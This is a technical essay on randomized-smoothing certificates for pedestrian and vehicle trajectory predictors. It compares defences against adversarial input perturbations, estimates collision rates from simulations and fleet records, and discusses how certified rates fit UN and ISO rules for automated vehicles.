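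The paper labels the third robot "Robust", but its predictions carry no guarantee because it adds only the denoiser, not the noisy copies, the median or the certified box. The noise was probably too large for the certificate anyway. If its size is in metres, an error of 0.2 in a single position is already twice the certified radius. The result is good evidence that cleaner input makes this robot safer, and a simple filter with no smoothing theory might help in the same way.

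A test of the certificate itself would have to compare two planners that use the same denoiser and smoothed predictions, with only one given the boxes. The boxes might prevent some collisions, but they might also leave the robot without a path, because in a dense crowd boxes more than a metre wide would cover much of the free space.

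## Does certification carry over from pedestrians to road vehicles?

The smoothing theorem applies to cars as well as pedestrians, but it does not guarantee that the bounds will be small enough to use. There is very little evidence on whether they are small enough for vehicles. Almost all published certificates for trajectory predictors are for pedestrians, and the main smoothing study for vehicles tested a defence without computing any certificate.

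### What is different about a car

Speed alone doesn't enlarge the certified box, even though a car at 15 m/s covers 72 m in 4.8 seconds and the woman covers only six. If a predictor extrapolates the average velocity over the observed track, the size of its box depends on how far ahead it predicts relative to how long it has observed the agent. The table shows results for this simple predictor on five data formats at R = 0.1 m. The L-GAP row uses the format of Figueiredo and colleagues.

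| Data | Observed positions | Time observed (s) | Time predicted (s) | Half-width of the box at the last step (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | 6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| TrajNet++ (pedestrians) | 9 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0.29 |
| NGSIM | 15 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| L-GAP | 10 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| nuScenes | 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.64 |

The widest of these boxes is 1.3 m across, which fits easily inside a traffic lane. Real vehicle predictors may produce wider boxes because many also take a map as input. Near a motorway exit, a small change in the track can switch the prediction from one lane to another. If the noisy runs split fairly evenly between the two, the box covers both lanes.

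A certificate for the observed track assumes a correct map, but the map can also be wrong. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks* (2023), small changes to the map raised prediction errors on nuScenes by 29% to 110%, and some of these attacks required no knowledge of the predictor. Smoothing could cover the map too, but the radius would have to be much larger. If a map contains 200 lane points and each may be off by 10 cm, the norm of the combined error can reach 1.4 m.

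### Noise that no car could drive

Gaussian noise on positions turns into much larger noise on accelerations. An acceleration computed from three successive positions, Δt seconds apart, has noise with a standard deviation of

√6 × σ/Δt²

in each direction. With σ = 0.25 m and the pedestrian interval of 0.4 seconds, this is 3.8 m/s². With ten positions a second it is 61 m/s², about six times what a top sports car can manage.

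The certificate is still valid, but a predictor trained on real driving may handle such copies badly, which makes the smoothed prediction less accurate.

The set of allowed perturbations has a similar problem. At ten positions a second, a perturbation of norm 0.1 m can change the acceleration at one moment by 24 m/s². Yet the same limit excludes a car that accelerates 0.2 m/s² harder throughout the 0.9 seconds of observation, because the difference in its position grows at every step. A ball around the observed positions describes sensor errors reasonably well, since they can jump from one frame to the next, but it poorly describes what an attacker can do by driving.

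Attack researchers deal with this by limiting speed and acceleration as well as position. Schumann and colleagues make the smoothing noise more realistic instead. Their position smoothing adds noise directly to the observed positions. Their control smoothing first works out which control inputs, such as accelerations, would produce the track. It then adds noise to these inputs and uses a motion model to turn them back into a track. To make the two methods comparable, the noise on the acceleration has a standard deviation of

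σₐ = √3 × σ/(√H³ × Δt²),

where H is the number of observed positions. For ten positions a tenth of a second apart, σ = 0.25 m corresponds to 1.4 m/s², which is ordinary driving. At σ = 1 m it is 5.5 m/s², and about half of the noisy tracks contain at least one acceleration change above 10 m/s². Control smoothing therefore avoids impossible motion only when σ is small.

A certificate based on control smoothing would also cover different errors. The method doesn't change the starting position or velocity, so the certificate would apply only if both are correct. If a sensor places the whole track 10 cm too far to the left, the control inputs stay the same, so no radius in control space describes the error.

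### Testing smoothing against attacks

Schumann and colleagues tested both methods on two neural predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT. The attacker turns left across the path of the oncoming self-driving car in the L-GAP scenes and enters a roundabout in front of it in the rounD scenes. The attack, taken from *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, changes the attacker's control inputs to increase the predictor's ADE, with a limit of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m on the perturbation. The smoothed prediction is the mean of 20 noisy runs.

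The table shows the ADE of Trajectron++ on the roundabouts, in metres. "In use" means the predictor was trained normally and smoothed only when making predictions.

| Smoothing | σ (m) | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Positions, in use | 0.25 | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Controls, in use | 0.25 | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| Controls, in use | 1.0 | 0.793 | 10.604 | 10.088 |
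| Positions, in training and use | 0.25 | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.724 |
| Controls, in training and use | 0.25 | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| Controls, in training and use | 1.0 | 0.916 | 0.892 | 0.943 |

Without smoothing, the smallest attack raises the error by a factor of 43. Control smoothing during both training and inference keeps the error under this attack to 0.487 m, but more than triples the error on clean data, from 0.116 to 0.376 m. With σ = 1 m, the same method gives almost the same error with or without an attack, but its clean error is eight times that of the original predictor. Control smoothing at σ = 1 m only during inference is worse than no defence, with an error of more than 10 m under attack.

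The roundabout result for Trajectron++ is also an outlier. In the other three combinations of predictor and dataset, the 0.25 m attack raised the error by only 22% to 60%, so smoothing had much less added error to correct. All smoothing in the next table was applied only while the predictor was in use, with σ = 0.25 m.

| Predictor and data | Smoothing | No attack (m) | 0.25 m attack (m) | 1 m attack (m) |
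|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| | Positions | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| | Controls | 0.637 | 0.749 | 2.563 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| | Positions | 1.420 | 1.617 | 2.723 |
| | Controls | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| | Positions | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| | Controls | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |

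Schumann and colleagues point out that each predictor has one setting that reduces the error under every attack on both datasets. For Trajectron++ it is position smoothing and for ADAPT it is control smoothing, both at σ = 0.25 m. However, they identified these settings from the test results, and for Trajectron++ on L-GAP the improvement is only 1% to 4%. Position smoothing is the wrong choice for ADAPT on the roundabouts, where it more than doubles the error with or without an attack.

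It is unclear why the predictors differ, but ADAPT may rely more on the last few positions. At ten positions a second, position noise of 0.25 m adds an error with a standard deviation of 3.5 m/s to the velocity between the last two positions. The matching control noise adds an error of only about 0.4 m/s. This difference would have much less effect on a predictor that averages over the whole track.

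### Did the attack take the smoothing into account?

The paper doesn't say whether the attack targeted the smoothed predictor or the original one. This matters because a defence often looks better against an attack that wasn't designed for it, as the polynomial filter did in the experiments of Saadatnejad and colleagues.

Some of the results suggest that the attack targeted the original predictor rather than the smoothed one. With position smoothing at σ = 1 m, ADAPT's error on L-GAP is 6.58 m without an attack but falls to 6.21, 6.00 and 5.72 m as the attack limit grows. An attacker targeting the smoothed predictor could always leave the track unchanged and get 6.58 m, so a successful attack on it should never reduce the error.

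The 10.6 m error on the roundabouts suggests instead that the attack was designed for the smoothed predictor. An attack designed for the original predictor would have done twice as much damage to the smoothed version as to its own target, which is possible but surprising. Neither clue is conclusive, because a search through 20 random runs can also fail by chance. Until someone repeats the test with an attack known to account for the noise, 0.487 m is best read as an optimistic figure for the defended predictor.

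Even a stronger attack would only measure how well the defence works, not certify it. Schumann and colleagues leave to future work whether certified regions for trajectories would be small enough to be useful. The median bound wouldn't apply to their predictor, which takes a mean. Even with a median, 20 runs would have given a very rough bound. At R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.25 m, 99.9% confidence in the upper edge alone would require setting it at the largest of the 20 predictions.

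### How large would R have to be?

Bahari and colleagues certify a radius that allows an error of 3.3 cm at each of nine positions, but the camera studies that Saadatnejad and colleagues cite found average errors above 20 cm.

The next table shows how the median bound changes as R increases, with σ fixed at 0.2 m. The number of noisy copies is the smallest that can give 99.9% confidence in one edge of the box. The half-width is for the predictor that averages velocity over nine positions.

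| Error at each of nine positions (cm) | R (m) | Exact upper percentile | Noisy copies needed | Half-width (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.1 | 69.1 | 19 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 93.3 | 100 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 99.87 | 5,114 | 1.75 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 99.9997 | about 2 million | 2.63 |

At 20 cm per position, the box is 3.5 m wide, about the width of a traffic lane, even for this very stable predictor. The edges also depend on the most extreme one or two predictions in a thousand, so a few strange outputs from a neural network could make the box far larger.

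To keep the upper edge at the 69.1st percentile with R = 0.6 m, σ would have to be 1.2 m. Some predictors can't work with that much noise. Smoothing positions at σ = 1 m raises ADAPT's clean error on L-GAP from 1.17 to 6.58 m, but Trajectron++'s only from 0.47 to 0.68 m. Pedestrian predictors also vary. In TrajRS, Zhang and colleagues found that σ = 1 m slightly reduced Trajectron++'s error, from 0.29 to 0.26 m, but nearly tripled MemoNet's, from 0.21 to 0.59 m. These errors are for the best of 20 predictions. A denoiser might help the vehicle predictors, but Schumann and colleagues didn't test one.

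The norm can also exaggerate how harmful an error is. A detector that sees only the back of a car may place its centre 20 cm too far back in every frame. This error has a norm of 0.6 m, but it leaves the estimated velocity unchanged and moves a constant-velocity prediction by only 20 cm. The certified box must still allow for the worst error of the same norm, which moves the nine-position average's prediction by 1.75 m. Choosing R sensibly therefore requires comparing whole tracks from a real detector with the correct ones, not just measuring the average error per frame.

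Bahari and colleagues had both measured and correct tracks for nuScenes but used them only for illustration. In the scenes they show, the smoothed predictions from both tracks stay within the certified box. They don't report how far apart the two tracks were, so some of the measured tracks may have been outside R, where the certificate guarantees nothing. Even ten such scenes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Although nuScenes is a driving dataset, the demonstration is part of a study of human trajectories, so it provides little evidence about predicting cars.

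### A certificate for one vehicle predictor

So far, only Figueiredo and colleagues (August 2026) seem to have certified a vehicle predictor. They used TrajFlow, which draws possible futures at random, on the left turns in L-GAP. They applied the noise to the nine accelerations and nine curvatures that produce the observed track. No certified box or certified collision rate appears to have been published for vehicles.

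The two clusters here are the noisy predictions in which the other driver waits and those in which he turns. Within each cluster, the method discards the highest and lowest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. The smoothed predictor then picks one of the two averages at random, with probability proportional to the size of its cluster. This avoids combining "wait" and "turn" into a forecast that the car will stop halfway across the junction, as plain averaging can.

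The certificate gives a minimum probability that the smoothed prediction falls within a set of regions, for any perturbation within the radius. The smoothing has to discard extreme values to keep that probability high. Suppose there is only one cluster, 85% of the noisy predictions fall inside its region, and R/σ is 0.5. After the worst perturbation, at least 70% still do. If the smoothed prediction is a plain average of 30 runs, all 30 must be inside, because one extreme prediction can pull the average out. The certified probability is then only 0.003%. Discarding the top and bottom 20% of values raises it to 17%, and discarding 40% at each end raises it to 92%.

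In a further test of 200 scenes, a self-driving car went ahead if the predicted probability that the other driver would wait was above 95%. Both cars went in 7.5% of scenes with plain averaging, 16.5% with trimmed averages and no clusters, and 2.5% with clusters. This supports keeping the two behaviours separate, but it doesn't test the certificate, because nobody attacked the input. Measuring only how often both cars went also doesn't show whether the self-driving car was too cautious, since a car that always waited would score 0%.

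This certificate is hard to compare with the ones for pedestrians because its radius combines accelerations and curvatures, which have different units. If only the accelerations change, a perturbation with a norm of 1 m/s² can move the last observed position by at most 16 cm, but curvature has no such simple conversion. One example in the paper uses σ = 1 for all 18 inputs. A curvature of 1 per metre means a turning radius of one metre, so unless the researchers rescaled the curvatures, much of this noise also produces paths that a car can't drive. Figueiredo and colleagues plot how the certified probability falls as the radius grows, but they don't report the average size of the regions in metres. Without that, it's unclear whether the certified region for a turning car leaves a planner any free space in the junction.

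## What can a certified collision rate add to a vehicle's safety evaluation?

A certified collision rate describes predicted paths on recorded scenes, while a safety evaluation must estimate how often a vehicle will crash. Evaluators have more direct evidence from simulations in which the vehicle acts on its predictions, and from crash records of vehicles already on the road. A certified rate is useful only if it covers something that these sources miss.

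### From predicted paths to real crashes

An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording, so the output can't change what happens next. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), a study of driving models, counts an open-loop collision when the car's predicted outline overlaps the recorded outline of another road user. Col and Certified-Col are also open-loop measures.

A planner can match the recorded path closely and still collide often. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) compares five planners in an open-loop test. The one trained only to imitate human drivers had the smallest position error after five seconds, 0.25 m, but collided in 30.6% of cases. The paper's planner had an error of 1.20 m and collided in 0.96%.

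In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car according to its plan, and the planner then replans from the new situation. The result depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) showed this by running one planner in several kinds of traffic for eight seconds at a time.

| Simulated traffic | Collision rate of the planner's car (%) |
|---|---|
| Recorded movements, which can't react to the car | 1.53 |
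| Rule-based drivers, which adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead | 2.33 |
| Neural network that reacts at every step (nuPlan-R) | 1.45 |
| Neural network that doesn't react | 8.92 |

The same planner's collision rate varies by a factor of six. The lowest simulated rate is probably the most realistic, because nuPlan-R's distribution of times to collision was the closest to that of real traffic.

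Fleet records count actual crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. It identifies 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 25% to 40% of the human rate.

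The comparison has weaknesses. Teoh and colleagues had to judge from written descriptions which crashes people would have reported, and Waymo supplied the mileage. The study leaves out motorways, and its result may not apply to other companies or new cities. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven groups of crash types.

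These rates aren't interchangeable. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), an improved planner had 5.62 collisions per kilometre on 220 simulated routes. That is about seven million times Waymo's rate per kilometre, but the two studies cover different situations and count different events.

| Evidence | Recent figure | What a low rate supports | What it leaves out |
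|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions on recorded scenes | Smoothed EqMotion: 10.6% standard, 57% certified | Predicted paths stay clear of the recorded people | How the vehicle acts and how others respond |
| Driving system in simulation | 1.45% in nuPlan-R | The planner avoids collisions in similar traffic | Behaviour and sensor faults that the simulator lacks |
| Vehicles on the road | Waymo: 1.28 crashes per million miles | These vehicles seldom crash where they now drive | New places, new software and attacks that nobody has tried |

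### Zero collisions don't prove a zero rate

Suppose a car completes n independent scenes without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a vehicle has no collisions in n test scenarios, the upper limit on its collision rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* used 100 scenarios for its closed-loop test, so even with no collisions the limit would be about 3%. With the 913 scenes in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, it would be about 0.33%.

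The same rule applies to distance. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, which supports a rate of at most 0.06 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so Waymo's record is compatible with a rate nearly three times as high. Showing that Waymo's rate is below the human one would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

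Rates this low are even harder to demonstrate with short simulations. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 80 m in an eight-second scene, so showing a crash rate as low as Waymo's overall rate would take about 47 million ordinary scenes without a collision. Testing difficult scenes finds failures faster, but the result no longer estimates the crash rate in everyday driving.

The certified limit on the collision rate holds only for scenes drawn from the same distribution as the test scenes. A thousand runs of the same ten scenes don't count as a thousand independent scenes, and daylight tests without a collision are weak evidence about driving at night.

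A certificate strengthens the result for each scene but doesn't increase the number of scenes tested. If 300 independent scenes all pass a certified test with correctly enlarged boxes, then at 95% confidence, at most 1% of similar scenes have a perturbation within R that makes the smoothed prediction collide. Without the certificate, 300 collision-free predictions would support a 1% limit only for the kind of input errors present in the test.

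Sampling error barely raises this limit. If a scene that should fail has at most a probability α of passing by mistake, the limit becomes 3/(n(1 − α)). With 300 scenes and α at 0.1% for the whole scene, it rises from 1% to 1.001%. Getting all 300 scenes to pass is harder, because published certified rates are around 50%.

Random testing can't easily replace the certificate within a scene. If 10,000 random sensor errors cause no collisions, the test supports an upper limit of 0.03% on the share of such errors that would cause one. It doesn't rule those errors out, and an attacker would search for them.

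### Two encounters at a kerb

A self-driving car approaches the woman at 10 m/s. She is walking along the pavement, 2 m to the side of the strip of road the car will cover. Her predicted path continues straight ahead, and her certified boxes extend at most 0.7 m towards the road, so their nearest edge is 1.3 m from that strip. With nobody else nearby, the scene passes the test, even if the test includes the car's planned path as well as other people's recorded paths.

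When the car is 14 m away, the pedestrian turns and walks into the road at 1.5 m/s. The car takes 0.8 seconds to detect the turn and then brakes at 6 m/s². It reaches her after about 1.6 seconds, still travelling at 5.3 m/s, when she is 0.4 m inside its path. The tracks are correct and the certificate holds, but the prediction is wrong.

In another encounter, she walks towards a crossing and the predictor expects her to stop 0.4 m short of the car's path. Her box again extends 0.7 m towards the road, so it reaches 0.3 m into that path and the scene fails. The car has already slowed to 3 m/s for the crossing and can stop within 3.2 m, including the distance it travels during the same reaction time. She stops at the kerb while the car is still 5 m away, so the car would have had room to stop even if she had continued.

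The outcomes differ because of her decision and the car's speed, neither of which the certificate covers. It also doesn't cover tracking errors larger than R, or cases where the detector misses her completely and there is no track to certify.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but doesn't perform well enough. For example, a small tracking error can make a predictor miss a pedestrian's turn. Developers who follow the standard look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and reduce the resulting risk.

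UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard covers predicting other road users' behaviour. Neither standard appears to require certified robustness, but a developer could use a certificate to support one claim in the argument.

Governments agreed on international rules for fully automated vehicles only in June 2026, when a UN forum approved them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Countries that follow the first text must still put it into national law. The second counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, according to a United Nations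 (2026) notice dated 30 July.

The rules depend heavily on the manufacturer's own argument for safety. In a UN meeting record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the co-chair of the drafting group explains that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists similar elements. According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, a system must not cause a collision and must detect and respond to relevant objects. The draft sets no numerical performance limits and does not require any particular technology.

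The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A proposed change to the guidance, published by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, without favouring any one approach. A competent driver slows down when a child is standing at the kerb, so good anticipation seems to be part of the requirement. But there is apparently no separate test of prediction. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised a related objection to the EU's separate draft rules, which require vehicles to anticipate hazards but include no explicit assessment of how well they do so.

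These accounts of the UN rules don't suggest that the rules require certified robustness or exclude it as evidence. A manufacturer could include a certificate in its safety case, but the approval authority would still have to decide how much weight to give it. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by another law firm, Shoosmiths, adds that no single validation method is sufficient, so manufacturers have to combine simulation, controlled tests and data from real roads.

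A certificate would be only a small part of a vehicle's safety case. Suppose measured tracks lie within R of the correct ones in 98% of scenes, and a conformal region covers the person's true position in 95%. Even if the certificate never fails, coverage is guaranteed in only 93% of scenes. The planner also still has to avoid the region.

### Should developers report certified rates?

Attacks are the best reason to report certified collision rates. Waymo's crash record reflects the sensor errors and road users that its cars encountered. If nobody tried to manipulate the predictor, millions of safe miles are little evidence that it would resist manipulation. A standard collision rate has the same weakness, as the attacks on D-Pool showed.

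A developer can also compute a certified rate before a vehicle goes on the road, whereas fleet evidence takes millions of miles to collect. The developer could then recompute the rate after every software update. If the scenes, R, σ and number of samples stay the same, an increase would mean that the predictor has become less stable or that its predicted paths run closer to other people. The standard rate alone might not show the loss of stability.

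One argument against relying on a certified collision rate is that the published boxes are so large that the rate depends heavily on how crowded the scenes are. The rate also can't serve as a pass mark, because a developer could lower it just by increasing σ. In addition, the usual certified radius is smaller than many real tracking errors.

Driving simulations raise a more basic doubt. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained two planners on different sets of dangerous scenes, then tested them in open and closed loop. The closed-loop test was NeuroNCAP. *PrismAD* (2026) defines NeuroNCAP's collision rate as the percentage of trials that end in a collision. The figures below are for the planner DiffusionDrive.

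| Training | Closed-loop collision rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 37.5 |
| Added dangerous scenes not aimed at any particular planner | 38.8 |
| Added scenes aimed at the planner's own weaknesses | 19.2 |

The scenes not aimed at any planner gave DiffusionDrive its best collision rate in the open-loop adversarial test but didn't make it safer in closed loop. The scenes aimed at its weaknesses gave a worse open-loop result but roughly halved its closed-loop collision rate. Certified-Col is also an open-loop measure of difficult cases, so it could mislead developers in the same way. However, this evidence comes from one planner and is indirect, because the study didn't test certificates.

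A planner can also reduce collisions by making less progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* removed the part of its planner that rewards progress and tested it on 36 routes. Collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the number of completed routes fell from 22 to 15. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through roadworks, points out that open-loop replay can't show this trade-off because the recording fixes how far the car travels. A planner that avoided every certified box might also look safe because it made less progress.

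A certified rate is therefore worth reporting as a measure of the predictor's stability, but it is not enough to justify approving a vehicle. The list of scenes that pass the standard test but fail the certified one may be more useful. A developer could search those scenes for harmful perturbations within R and run them in closed loop, starting with the scenes where the enlarged box reaches somebody earliest. For comparison, the developer could run the same search on scenes that pass both tests. If the car crashed just as often in those, the certified rate would not help find dangerous scenes.
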